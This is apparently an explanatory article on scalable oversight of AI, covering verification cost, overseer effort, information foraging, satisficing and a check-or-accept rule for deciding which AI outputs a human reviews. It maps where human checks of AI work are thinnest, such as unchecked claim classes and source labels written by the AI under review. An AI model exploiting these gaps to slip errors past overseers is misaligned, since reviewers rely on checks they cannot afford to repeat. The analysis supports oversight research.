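# Verification cost and overseer effort in scalable oversight

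## Why can human checking limit the oversight of AI?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to keep human supervision of AI reliable when people cannot fully evaluate the AI's work unaided. The overseer is the person who must accept, reject or correct an AI system's output or action. Much of the literature is about future systems that outperform their supervisors at most things. But supervision can also fail because overseers lack time, and time is already short in software engineering.

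A November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, gives some idea of the shortage of code review capacity. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% named this capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said that each developer now opens at least 25% more pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) than before AI tools arrived, and 67% said that the requests had grown in size. Developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it, according to 82% of respondents, but 58% said they understand the intent of the code without understanding every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

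The survey recorded opinions rather than measured hours, and its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review. Sonar, another vendor with an interest in the answer, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and reported a "verification bottleneck". Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review capacity in large organisations was already scarce before coding agents began to produce changes. The surveys therefore show only that people whose job includes reviewing code report that the volume of code has grown beyond what they have time to review.

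### Where the idea of scalable oversight comes from

The effort of human checking was part of the idea of scalable oversight from early on. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues sorted possible AI accidents by cause. They used "scalable oversight" for the case in which a designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it by asking a human, but evaluating it often would take too much effort. For a robot that cleans an office, the ideal measure is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend a few hours on every training example, so the designer relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug would score well on that signal, even though a user who inspected the office closely would be unhappy with the result.

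The user in this example can tell a clean office from a dirty one and lacks only the time to check. Amodei and colleagues therefore treated human attention as a "limited oversight budget". They suggested combining rare, thorough evaluations with frequent, imperfect ones, and letting the learning system request a thorough evaluation when it would learn the most from one. Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with a related proposal called informed oversight, in which the system produces a report alongside its action to help the overseer evaluate what it did.

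Later definitions put more weight on ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. It proposes studying this problem on tasks where human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems both fail. In its experiments, participants who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike described the worry that AI systems take on harder tasks while the difficulty of the tasks humans can reliably evaluate does not increase.

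The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the need for scalable oversight to two practical challenges, the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the AI behaviour being evaluated. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a sharper distinction. It classes mistakes that people make from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and their inability to evaluate difficult work even with perfect information and extended time as fundamental.

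Solving the ability problem might not solve the cost problem, even though the cost problem is labeled "tractable". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, considers a case in which AI assistance makes it possible to determine whether any given action of a very powerful model is acceptable. Checking every action this way would still cost too much during training, and even more after release. The plan therefore assigns most of the checking to cheaper AI judges, while acknowledging that they will be less accurate than the expensive oversight they replace.

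### Whether overseers can check, and whether they will

Overseer effort is the checking that a person actually does. It is easy to confuse with the person's ability to find out that an output is wrong, given the time and the means.

Research on AI assistance often measures only the first. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, for example, define verification as a user's ability to assess whether a coding agent's output is correct, and express it as

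V = E[A(s, y*)],

where s is the person's verdict on an output, y* is the true verdict, and A is a measure of agreement such as accuracy. The formula averages over outputs on which the person has given a verdict. It puts no price on reaching one. In ordinary work an overseer looks at some outputs and waves the rest through, and a second quantity then matters, the check rate: the share of claims, outputs or actions that the overseer examines before accepting them. If errors are spread evenly over what the overseer examines and what they skip, then

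detection rate = check rate × chance of catching an error in an item examined,

where the detection rate is the share of all actual errors that the overseer catches. This is elementary arithmetic and no finding of Wang and colleagues, but it shows how far apart ability and results can drift. An expert who catches nine errors in ten, and who examines a quarter of the material, catches 22.5% of the errors. Making the expert infallible raises that to 25%. Doubling the check rate raises it to 45%.

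Some lawyers don't check AI output even though they are clearly able to, since looking up a cited case is a basic professional skill. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which counsel admitted revising a brief with a generative AI tool without verifying its citations. The corrected brief dropped the quotation marks around the invented quotations but still misdescribed the cases. In another Delaware matter, reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge fined only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Such cases cannot show how common the lapse is, because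 courts hear only about the errors that someone notices.

Overseers who check everything may save little time by using AI. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient reports in 24 cases. They rated the drafts 4.86 on a scale where 5 was their own usual standard, and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content, but reported no significant time savings. Because they remained responsible for each report, they had to verify all of it, including the roughly nine-tenths that needed no change. The trial was small and measured perceived rather than clocked time, but it illustrates that when checking takes a lot of effort, an organisation must either skip checks and let errors through or do them all and lose much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

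### What a single check costs

A reviewer might receive an AI-written report containing 40 factual claims, each with a source, and have to decide whether to pass it on. One claim is that a programme cut hospital admissions by 12%, and its source is a 60-page evaluation. The verification cost of this claim is the time and mental effort the reviewer needs to find out whether it is right. This cost has three parts.

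- **Access cost** is what the reviewer spends on reaching the evidence: opening the evaluation, getting past a login page perhaps, and finding the table with the admissions figures.
- **Reading cost** is what it takes to absorb the table and the text around it.
- **Judging cost** is the effort of deciding what the table shows about the claim. The 12% may hold only for patients over 65, or the fall may have begun before the programme did.

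This division is a working simplification. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, gives a longer list for scientific papers. A verifier has to identify the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claims, evaluate the methods and keep track of the limitations. Locating evidence is mostly access, and much of the rest is judging. Ma holds that tracing whether claims follow from their support often takes the most effort. Ma also points out that an author organises an argument once, but every reader who wants to check it must take it apart again.

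The parts need separate names because a tool may reduce one without reducing the others. For example, *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) notes that automated search can surface many plausible sources with little effort, but only a few of them can be read and cross-checked within a limited budget. Similarly, a passing software test may spare a developer from reading the code, but when an AI system has written both the code and the test, the developer must find out whether the test captures what they wanted. Wang and colleagues call this a lateral shift in mental load. Before doing any of this work, a person has to choose which source to open, a choice that information foraging theory models on the way animals look for food.

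Suppose, for illustration, that the three parts together take four minutes per claim, so the 40 claims take two hours and forty minutes. The time a better tool could save depends on which part it shortens. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) had 22 people check statistical claims in a data-driven article, using a browser panel that put the underlying data, charting tools and an AI assistant beside the text. Such a panel removes most of the time spent getting to the source, which the reviewer with 40 different sources would have to do 40 times. People still have to read and judge the evidence, and the participants did this by comparing the AI's conclusions with the data, mainly using charts.

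### Why checking can be easier than producing and still not happen

A common reason for optimism about oversight is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. The usual argument is that producing a solution means finding it among a vast number of candidates, while checking means assessing a candidate already found. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) relates this to computer science, explaining that anyone with a reliable checker can produce solutions by proposing candidates and testing them one by one, so the extra work of producing a solution is the search. Whether clever methods can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question, which remains open. *The Future of Facts* (2026) treats the psychological counterpart for facts as a separate kind of gap, in which people find it easier to recognise a name in a list than to recall it.

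Experiments with people support the idea, at least for simple material. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked 195 adults to solve elementary mathematics problems and to grade written solutions to other problems. They solved 80.8% of the problems correctly. They also correctly graded 74.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning, and grading took significantly less time than solving. They had marked difficulty only with solutions from which the experimenters had deleted an essential step, where their accuracy fell close to chance. An overseer of longer work might well have the same trouble noticing that a report leaves out evidence, though the experiment did not test that.

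Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of a program that may be straightforward to write but needs a full audit to show that it has no security holes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a more general reason. When a question has many right answers, a producer can pick an easy one, but a checker must judge whatever answer is submitted. For example, drawing one network with more links than another is enough to produce two with different structures, but establishing that two arbitrary networks differ can be far harder. According to *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, the difficulty of checking depends on whether there is a "bounded check", a short test that settles the matter. Where there is one,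 overseeing an AI takes less effort than doing the work. Unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments usually have none, so the overseer must be competent enough to have done the work alone.

Even where the rule holds, a reviewer deciding how to spend a day needs to compare the total checking time with the hours available, not with the time needed to write the reports. Suppose the reviewer would have needed three working days, or 24 hours, to research and write the 40-claim report. Checking it takes two hours and forty minutes, about a ninth as long. But an AI system now produces the report in minutes. If it delivers five such reports a day, checking them all in full takes more than thirteen hours a day, even though each report takes no longer to check than before.

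According to Ma, the effort needed to verify one artifact, multiplied by the number of artifacts, must stay within what a community can collectively provide. Artifacts used to take more effort to produce, which kept their number down and filtered out some careless work. In mathematics, verification has already become the bottleneck, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), because papers now appear much faster than referees can read them. Even with a fact-checking agent doing the checking, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *VEX-Bench* that verifying AI-written misinformation cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating it.

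Economists have begun to model the same gap. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) contrast the rapidly falling cost of automation with the cost of verification, which stays high because it takes human time. They distinguish what AI agents can do from what people "can afford to verify". On their account, chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread widely partly because users could check each result in seconds. As tasks lengthen, a firm may find it profitable to release work that nobody has verified, since the firm keeps the gains and others bear part of the risk. This is a prediction from a model, but *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes a budgeting habit that would have the same effect, in which companies often pay for AI licences before they pay for the capacity to verify the output.

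Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that watching AI systems less closely shifts the human work to before and after the agent acts. If nobody approves an agent's individual steps, someone must decide beforehand what it may access or change, then validate the result and repair any damage. Checking after a payment or message has been sent may take less effort, but it is too late to prevent the mistake.

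Proposals for scaling oversight can thus be judged by which parts of checking they make easier for someone like the reviewer with 40 claims. Citations to the exact passage behind each claim would spare the reviewer much of the search through sources. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, so the reviewer could concentrate on the few points where they disagree. Decomposition splits the report into smaller parts, which the reviewer could check one at a time or divide among colleagues.

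## How do people decide where to look for evidence and when to move on?

The reviewer with 40 claims has to choose which source to open and when to leave it for another. Information foraging theory treats both decisions like the ones animals face when they look for food. A bird finds berries more slowly as it empties a bush. Eventually it does better to fly to a fresh bush, even though the flight takes time and yields no food. According to the theory, people seeking information also weigh the value of what they find against the time it takes to find it.

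Pirolli and Card introduced the information foraging approach in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (1995), borrowing their equations from biology. They argued that designers of search tools should focus more on making good use of the user's time than on collecting more information. They set out the full theory in *Information foraging* (1999). Its patch models describe how long people stay in a patch, which is a place where evidence is clustered, such as a document, a log or a section of code. Its diet models describe which items people pursue. Information scent refers to the cues, such as a link's wording, that people use to guess what a source contains before they open it.

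Nwagwu (2024), in *Thirty-two years of research on information foraging theory*, counted 449 papers on the theory by 933 researchers, and reports that studies have confirmed the ideas of patches and scent. Many of those studies concern people who browse the web or use search tools to find something. An overseer wants to know whether something is wrong, so the theory needs some adapting before it applies to oversight.

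### The rate of gain

The theory starts from an equation for the rate of gain, which biologists know as Holling's disc equation:

R = U / (Ts + Th).

U is the net value of what the forager gains, Ts is the time spent searching, and Th is the time spent exploiting, or "handling", what they find. Someone who spends 20 minutes finding documents and 40 minutes reading them, and gets 12 useful facts, has a rate of gain, R, of 12 facts an hour. The theory assumes that people adjust their behaviour to raise R as far as their limited knowledge of their surroundings allows.

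Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a study for Canada's defence research agency of how the theory might help intelligence analysts, sets out a second form that is more useful for prediction:

R = λg / (1 + λh).

Here λ is the number of sources a person reaches per minute of searching, g is the average gain from each, and h is the minutes each takes to exploit. R rises with λ but can never exceed g/h, the gain per minute spent exploiting a source. Even if a tool made access to sources instant, the reviewer would still be limited by how fast they can read and judge them.

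For the reviewer, the terms of the theory might translate as follows.

| Foraging term | In the reviewer's work |
|---|---|
| Prey | Evidence about a claim, or an error in it |
| Patch | A cited report, a log, a section of code |
| Travel between patches | Access cost |
| Time in a patch | Reading and judging cost |
| Scent | The label on a citation: title, publisher, page number |
| Diet | The kinds of claim that the reviewer checks at all |

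In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) applied foraging theory to people trying to assess what they believed was an AI player of the strategy game StarCraft. They treated these people as predators, the information they wanted as prey, and locations on the game map as patches. Extending the theory to oversight, with errors as prey, citation labels as scent and access cost as travel time, is an inference that neither Penney and colleagues nor Pirolli and Card tested.

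### When to leave a source

The marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, gives the best moment to leave a patch. A forager should go when the patch's current yield per minute has fallen to the average yield of the whole environment, with travel time included in the average. Anyone who leaves earlier gives up minutes that would have paid better than average, and anyone who stays longer could be earning more elsewhere. If all patches are alike, g(t) is the gain after t minutes in one of them, and T is the travel time, the best stay t* satisfies

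g′(t*) = g(t*) / (T + t*).

The left side is the current rate of gain and the right side is the average rate.

This gives a reason to leave early only if returns diminish. Pirolli and Card used the example of Scatter/Gather, a browser that sorted large collections of documents into clusters and listed the titles in each. Relevant and irrelevant titles appeared in random order, so a user found relevant ones at a steady rate and had no reason to abandon a cluster halfway through. Sorting the titles by relevance would have put most of the relevant ones near the top, so users could have left sooner. A reviewer reading a log in which errors could be anywhere is like the user with the unsorted list. If the main table of a 60-page evaluation holds most of the evidence on a claim, returns diminish quickly once the reviewer has found the table.

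A worked example shows how access cost enters. Suppose that each of the reviewer's sources bears on one claim, and that after t minutes in a source the reviewer has gained a share 1 − e^(−t/2) of the evidence it holds. That is 39% after one minute, 63% after two and 86% after four. Putting this curve into Charnov's condition and rearranging gives

e^(t/2) = 1 + (T + t)/2,

which has to be solved numerically. The results for two access times, with invented but not outlandish numbers, are these.

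| | Reaching a source takes 1 minute | Reaching a source takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best stay in each source | 1.7 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Share of its evidence gained | 58% | 81% |
| Sources opened per hour | about 22 | about 7 |
| Minutes per hour spent on access | 22 | 36 |

Longer access times therefore predict fewer and longer looks, because when the next source takes longer to reach, it makes sense to get more out of the current one first. The closer reading does not make up for the sources missed. Suppose the reviewer has one hour for the 40 claims, and the chance of catching an error in a claim equals the share of its evidence the reviewer gains. If each source takes one minute to access, the reviewer checks 55% of the claims and catches about 32% of the errors. If access takes five minutes, the reviewer checks 18% of the claims and catches about 15% of the errors.

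Faster reading has a different effect from faster access. If the reviewer could take in evidence twice as fast, with access still at one minute, the best stay would drop from 1.7 minutes to about 1.1. The reviewer would open about 28 sources an hour and gain 68% of the evidence in each, both higher than before. Faster access also raises the number of sources, but it lowers the share gained from each. Bryant gives the general result that shortening travel and speeding up gains within a patch both shorten the best stay. On this theory, an organisation that makes sources quicker to open should expect its reviewers to open more of them and skim them more.

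Leaving a source somewhat too early or too late also makes fairly little difference to how much evidence a reviewer gathers. If the time needed to access each source rose from one minute to five, a reviewer who still left each source after 1.7 minutes would gather only about 12% less evidence per hour than one who adjusted perfectly. People could therefore get the timing quite wrong and have little reason to notice.

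### Which claims to pursue

A reviewer has to decide which claims are worth checking before deciding how long to stay with a source. *Information Farming* (2026) distinguishes a specialist strategy, which uses only a few high-value sources, from a generalist strategy, which uses a wider range. The diet model bases this choice on the profitability of each kind of item, which is its expected gain divided by the time it takes to handle.

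Pirolli and Card took three results from the biological version of the model. First, a forager should rank the kinds of item by profitability and work down the list, adding a kind only if its profitability at least matches the average rate of gain from the kinds above it. Second, the forager should take every item of a given kind or none, which is called the zero-one rule. Third, whether a kind belongs in the diet does not depend on how often it turns up, so someone with more profitable things to do should ignore junk mail whether one piece or fifty arrive in a week.

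Bryant repeats Pirolli's example of a woman who runs a business by email. Each order earns her $10 and takes a minute to process. A piece of junk mail also takes a minute, and one in a hundred saves her $10, so reading junk is worth 10 cents a minute on average. If she receives two orders in an eight-hour day, processing only orders earns her about 4 cents a minute, counting the time between orders, so the junk is worth reading. If she receives one order an hour, processing only orders earns her about 16 cents a minute, so she should delete the junk unread. The amount of junk she receives doesn't affect the decision in either case.

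The same reasoning can be applied to the reviewer, again with invented numbers. Suppose one in ten statistical claims is wrong and each takes four minutes to check, while one in a hundred background claims, such as dates and job titles, is wrong and each takes one minute. If the reviewer catches every error examined, 100 minutes of checking uncovers 2.5 errors in statistical claims or one in background claims. If 25 of the 40 claims in each report are statistical, checking all 125 in the five reports that arrive each day would take more than eight hours. A reviewer who followed the diet model would never check a background claim, however many there were.

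A reviewer with a good diet, meaning a good choice of which kinds of output to check, catches more errors than the detection-rate formula predicts for evenly spread errors, because the checks go where the errors are. But the reviewer never checks some classes of output, so every error in those classes gets through. The diet model can allow for the seriousness of errors by giving more weight to catching a wrong payment date than a wrong job title, but only if the reviewer knows beforehand which background claims would be serious if wrong.

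### Guessing what a source holds

People usually have to choose a source before they can know its value, judging by a title, a snippet of text or the publisher's name. Pirolli and colleagues built a computer model of this process called SNIF-ACT. In the model, the words on a link activate related concepts in a simulated memory, and the link has a strong "scent" if much of that activation reaches the concepts in the user's goal. Bryant reports that the model fit recordings of real web users well. The users tended to click links with a strong scent, and the average scent of the available links dropped just before they left a site. The detailed recordings came from only four people working on two tasks.

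Unreliable scent adds a lot of work when the evidence is several steps away. Bryant reproduces Pirolli's hypothetical calculation, in which a link sometimes leads the user away from the target. If this happens no more than about 10% of the time, the number of pages the user must view hardly grows with distance. At higher error rates, it grows steeply. A citation to the 60-page evaluation directs the reviewer to the right document but doesn't show where the admissions figures are. This problem is one reason designers of citation interfaces are interested in foraging theory.

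*Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of blind people looking for technical help, found that vague link labels, inconsistent terms and quoted text mixed in with replies made it hard to tell where the useful parts of online forums were. Generative AI tools had a stronger information scent and attracted people as an easier place to start. People routinely switched between forums and AI tools, which the researchers interpreted as the switching that foraging theory predicts when returns decline. But the evidence on blind users is mixed. *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour, 2024) cites earlier research in which people using screen readers showed no sign of following scent.

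A strong scent can also mislead. *Conversations over Clicks* (2025) describes leads that its first author noticed in a chatbot's answers. Some proved valuable, but one that looked promising was AI-generated nonsense whose details no external source could confirm.

Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour suggest that chatbots change the foraging problem. A page of search results shows many patches side by side, so the user has some idea of what they give up by choosing one. A chatbot returns a single answer in one long, growing patch, and the user has no sense of the alternatives. They propose that chatbot users instead rely on trust, built up from reputation and past experience, as web users rely on scent. They offer these ideas as hypotheses to test. If they are right, an overseer reading an AI's report has a similar handicap, since the report lists the sources the AI chose and omits the ones it passed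 over. The AI under review may also have written the labels that the overseer uses as scent when deciding which source to open.

Overseers can also look for evidence outside the AI's output. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) described searching Google, comparing other websites to see whether the information was consistent, and following the supplied links when the task was consequential. These checks bring back the effort of finding sources, which the AI was supposed to remove. One respondent complained that having to check the results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

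### How closely people follow the model

Charnov's theorem assumes that foragers know the average rate of gain in their environment, which they seldom do. *Fishing for the Right Words* (Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2009) tested what people do instead. Sixty German speakers had an hour to find German nouns in random sequences of nine letters, earning €0.20 for each noun. They could abandon a sequence at any time, but then had to wait 25 seconds for the next one. Half worked on sequences that contained similar, moderate numbers of nouns, and the other half on a mixture of sequences with many nouns and sequences with few.

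The two groups behaved almost identically. Each word found delayed the switch by about 13 seconds on average, with no significant difference between the groups. They ought to have differed, because finding a word when sequences vary widely is a sign that the current one is rich and a reason to stay. If the sequences are all much alike, finding a word mainly means that one fewer is left to find, so it is a weaker reason to stay and perhaps a reason to leave. A finer analysis found one small effect of the number of words found, in the predicted direction, but only for the mixed sequences. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people fished in a series of virtual ponds, had found the same lack of adjustment.

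The time since the last success did matter. Wilke and colleagues found that people were 2.5 times as likely to leave 30 seconds after finding a word as 5 seconds after. People also used scent, staying longer with sequences made up of common letters, which did contain more words. Overall, they stayed too long. If they had left every sequence after 70% of the time they spent on it, they would have found words about 10% faster, and 50 of the 60 people would have improved their results. Bryant reports that Payne, Duggan and Neth found that people doing similar puzzles seemed to allow themselves a certain time for a task and extend it a little with each success.

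People in these experiments behaved broadly as the theory predicts, but not exactly optimally. They responded to scent and to falling returns, but used rules of thumb that they did not adapt much to their surroundings. We can only infer that overseers use the same rules, but if they do, it could matter a good deal. Finding an error is a much stronger reason to search the rest of a report harder when the AI system's error rate varies from report to report than when it is steady. Word-puzzle solvers facing the equivalent choice treated the two situations alike. Overseers might also stop searching after the same time without finding an error, whether the work is good or its errors are hard to spot.

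People who assess an agent in action face a messier task. Penney and colleagues had ten pairs of students watch a 16-minute StarCraft replay, with controls to pause, rewind and inspect any part of the map. They told the students that one of the players was an AI, though both were human professionals. New events appeared faster than anyone could examine them. Three pairs picked a path through the game and ignored the rest. The two pairs that rewound most spent 55 and 61 minutes on the replay, and a member of one still said, "I can't keep track of all of it!" Participants missed events that were important to them. They also didn't always look for information in the quickest way. One pair made seven separate moves around the game to find out what a player was building, although a menu two clicks away listed everything under construction.

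This exploratory study had 20 participants and did not measure how far their searches fell short of the best possible one. It is still a useful corrective to the berry bush example, because the log of a running AI agent changes while the overseer reads it, much as the game did, and an overseer can only weigh the effort of the routes they think of.

### When a search finds nothing

Participants in the word puzzle saw a green circle and the word "Correct!" after each valid noun, so they always knew what they had gained. Overseers looking for errors get no such signal. If a reviewer reads a report for ten minutes and finds no errors, the report may have none or the reviewer may have searched badly, and both cases feel the same to the reviewer.

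Suppose half of all reports contain a serious error. If a careful search that catches such errors 80% of the time finds nothing, there is a 17% chance that the report contains one. If a cursory search that catches them 20% of the time finds nothing, the chance is still 44%. An empty result doesn't show how good the search was, so the reviewer has to know that separately to tell these cases apart.

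Bryant raises a related difficulty for intelligence analysts, who rarely get feedback because the outcomes of the events they assess become known only long afterwards. Biologists can use calories as a rough measure of gain, but there is no comparable measure for information, because its relevance depends on the analyst's task and changes as the analyst's understanding develops. Bryant suggests that finding such a measure may be the main challenge in applying the theory to intelligence work.

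The missing feedback also limits how far models of people checking AI apply to overseers. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, models a person deciding whether to check an AI assistant's verdict on a claim. The probability of checking falls as the assistant seems more reliable and as the check takes more effort, much as a forager's would. But after every claim, the person receives a correct, independent explanation that reveals whether the verdict was right, and uses it to update their estimate of the assistant's reliability. Trattner designed the model for teaching, where someone can supply these explanations, and has so far explored it only in simulations. An overseer at work usually has nobody to supply them. If they count every search that finds no error as a correct output, a run of poor searches will make the AI look more reliable than it is.

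One way around the problem is to treat evidence, rather than errors, as the prey. A reviewer who finds the table of hospital admissions can see that the search has succeeded, whether the table supports the claim or contradicts it. The example with one-minute and five-minute access treated evidence this way. This approach works well enough for the effort of accessing and reading evidence, but less well for the effort of judging it. The reviewer may find the table without noticing that admissions began to fall before the programme started, and will have no sign that they missed it.

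Foraging and oversight also differ in their aims. A foraging bird loses nothing by leaving berries on a bush, because other berries are just as good. In foraging theory, the best strategy is therefore the one with the highest average rate of gain, regardless of what is left behind. But a lawyer verifying ten citations cannot make up for missing an invented case by reading the other nine closely. For such work, the highest rate of gain may be the wrong target, and overseers need a standard for how much checking each item requires. In practice, many probably stop when the result seems good enough, which is known as satisficing.

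## When do people decide they have checked enough?

Someone selling a house often has to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. Herbert Simon used this example in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to ask how people choose when they cannot compare all the options. His seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon saw no evidence that people calculate the best option in choices of any complexity, though economists usually assumed a decision-maker who knows every option and can do so.

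Psychologists call a standard like the $15,000 an aspiration level. Simon named this way of choosing "satisficing" in a 1956 follow-up paper, according to *Satisficing*, a review of more than 60 years of research on the idea (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022). Simon was writing about choices between options such as offers or chess moves, so applying the idea to an overseer deciding when to stop looking for evidence is an inference.

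### Stopping at the first thing that is good enough

In Simon's model, as Artinger and colleagues summarise it, a person sets an aspiration level, searches, and takes the first option that meets it. If nothing meets it within a certain time, the person changes the level and searches again.

The reviewer with 40 claims might accept a claim once a respectable source gives the same figure as the report. If a health ministry press release repeats that the programme cut hospital admissions by 12%, the reviewer moves on without opening the 60-page evaluation, which would have shown that the figure holds only for patients over 65.

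Simon allowed a satisficer to have several standards at once, each with its own aspiration level. A house buyer could set one each for price, size and location without working out how many extra square metres would make up for a longer commute. The reviewer might likewise require that the source exists, that its publisher is reputable and that the numbers match.

Satisficing is attractive because it saves so much work. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he could limit his search to fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions.

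Aspiration levels also change with experience. Simon suggested that they rise when people easily find satisfactory options and fall when people struggle to find any. Someone who finds none can widen the search instead of lowering the standard, and Simon expected more persistent people to do this more. For example, a reviewer who cannot get past a journal's paywall might look for a free copy of the article or settle for the abstract.

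Some of the best field evidence comes from people selling things. Artinger and Gigerenzer studied dealers in the online used-car market and found that nearly all started with a high price, held it for a fixed time and then lowered it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. Dealers with more competitors nearby waited less time before each cut. Artinger and colleagues describe another study, of taxi drivers. For most drivers, simple stopping rules, such as working a fixed number of hours or earning a fixed amount, predicted the end of a shift better than models of utility maximisation did.

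People sometimes keep looking after they find something satisfactory. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe tracked the eye movements of people choosing between brands of instant noodles. A satisficing model predicted their behaviour much better than a utility model, but after finding a brand that met all their standards, people looked up some further information before they finished. Overseers may likewise take a quick second look after finding a first supporting source.

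### Stopping when the next search is not worth it

Simon also worked out, in an appendix, the lowest price the house seller should accept. The seller should refuse any offer below what they can expect to get by waiting and continuing to choose well. Suppose that one offer arrives on each of three days, that every amount between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and that the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. The third offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. Half of second-day offers will be at least $15,000, and these average $17,500. The seller will refuse the other half and can then expect $15,000 on the third day. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect $16,250, so they should refuse anything lower on the first day.

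Deciding when to stop checking is an optimal stopping problem. When searching takes effort, the solution is to continue as long as the expected benefit of the next search outweighs the effort it requires. The marginal value theorem, which is about when a forager should leave a patch, uses similar reasoning, but there staying means giving up the yield available elsewhere.

Someone who searches optimally can look much like a satisficer. Artinger and colleagues note that in many search problems, the best strategy is to set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it. In the "secretary problem", an employer sees candidates in random order, can judge each only against those already seen, and cannot return to a rejected one. The employer is most likely to hire the best candidate by rejecting the first 37% and then taking the first one who is better than all of those.

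An optimal stopper calculates the standard from the costs and likely returns of further search, while a satisficer adjusts it by trial and error. A falling standard doesn't prove that someone is satisficing, because an optimal stopper's standard can fall too. The lowest offer the house seller should accept drops from $16,250 to $15,000, and then to any offer, only because the deadline is approaching.

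### Whether satisficing is optimisation in disguise

Many economists have concluded that satisficing and optimal search are really one theory. In George Stigler's influential 1961 model of search, someone buying a used car, for example, keeps looking until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain. *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (Callebaut, 2007) quotes a "hallway syllogism" that the political scientist Jonathan Bendor formulated to reject it. According to the syllogism, Simon's theory of rationality comes down to satisficing, and satisficing is only a theory of search that counts the costs of computation, so Simon merely adjusted the theory of optimal search. Pirolli and Card made a milder claim when they introduced information foraging, writing that satisficing can often be characterised as local optimisation by someone with limited resources and imperfect information.

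In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) complained that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle" of utility maximisation. He conceded that aspiration levels which adapt to experience might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimisation with search costs included, but he objected that people cannot carry out that optimisation. To find the best price, someone selling a house needs almost complete information about the offers that will arrive on every future day. A seller without that information can still start with a high price and adjust it in response to offers.

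Adding search costs to a decision problem also makes it harder to solve, because the person must then work out how much information to gather as well as what to choose. Collins, in *Four perspectives on human decision making*, attributes this point to Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who has developed Simon's ideas. Working out how much to gather also takes effort, so a perfect optimiser would have to decide how much effort to spend on deciding, and so on without end. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, counts this regress among the two best-known paradoxes in the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces a related worry from the statistician Leonard Savage. Taken literally, decision theory requires someone who bets on a remote digit of π to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected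 that any attempt to include the effort of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

These replies are persuasive about how people think, but a reviewer who has never calculated the value of a check could still have learned habits that match the calculation. Artinger and colleagues report that in experiments, people who can learn from experience come close to an optimal stopping rule. House sellers and job seekers see the offers they turn down, but an overseer who stops too early rarely finds out what the next source would have shown. There is therefore less reason to expect overseers' habits to become optimal.

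### The check-or-accept rule

The optimising theory is still useful because it gives a definite prediction to compare with people's behaviour. Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the overseer's loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. L and c must be in the same unit, such as minutes of the overseer's time.

Accepting the claim unchecked costs pL on average. Checking it costs c, plus an average of p(1 − d)L for errors that the check misses. The overseer should therefore check when

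c + p(1 − d)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

This is elementary decision theory, not a finding about overseers. It assumes that a check never makes a correct claim look wrong, and that L is the loss from an error minus the effort of correcting it.

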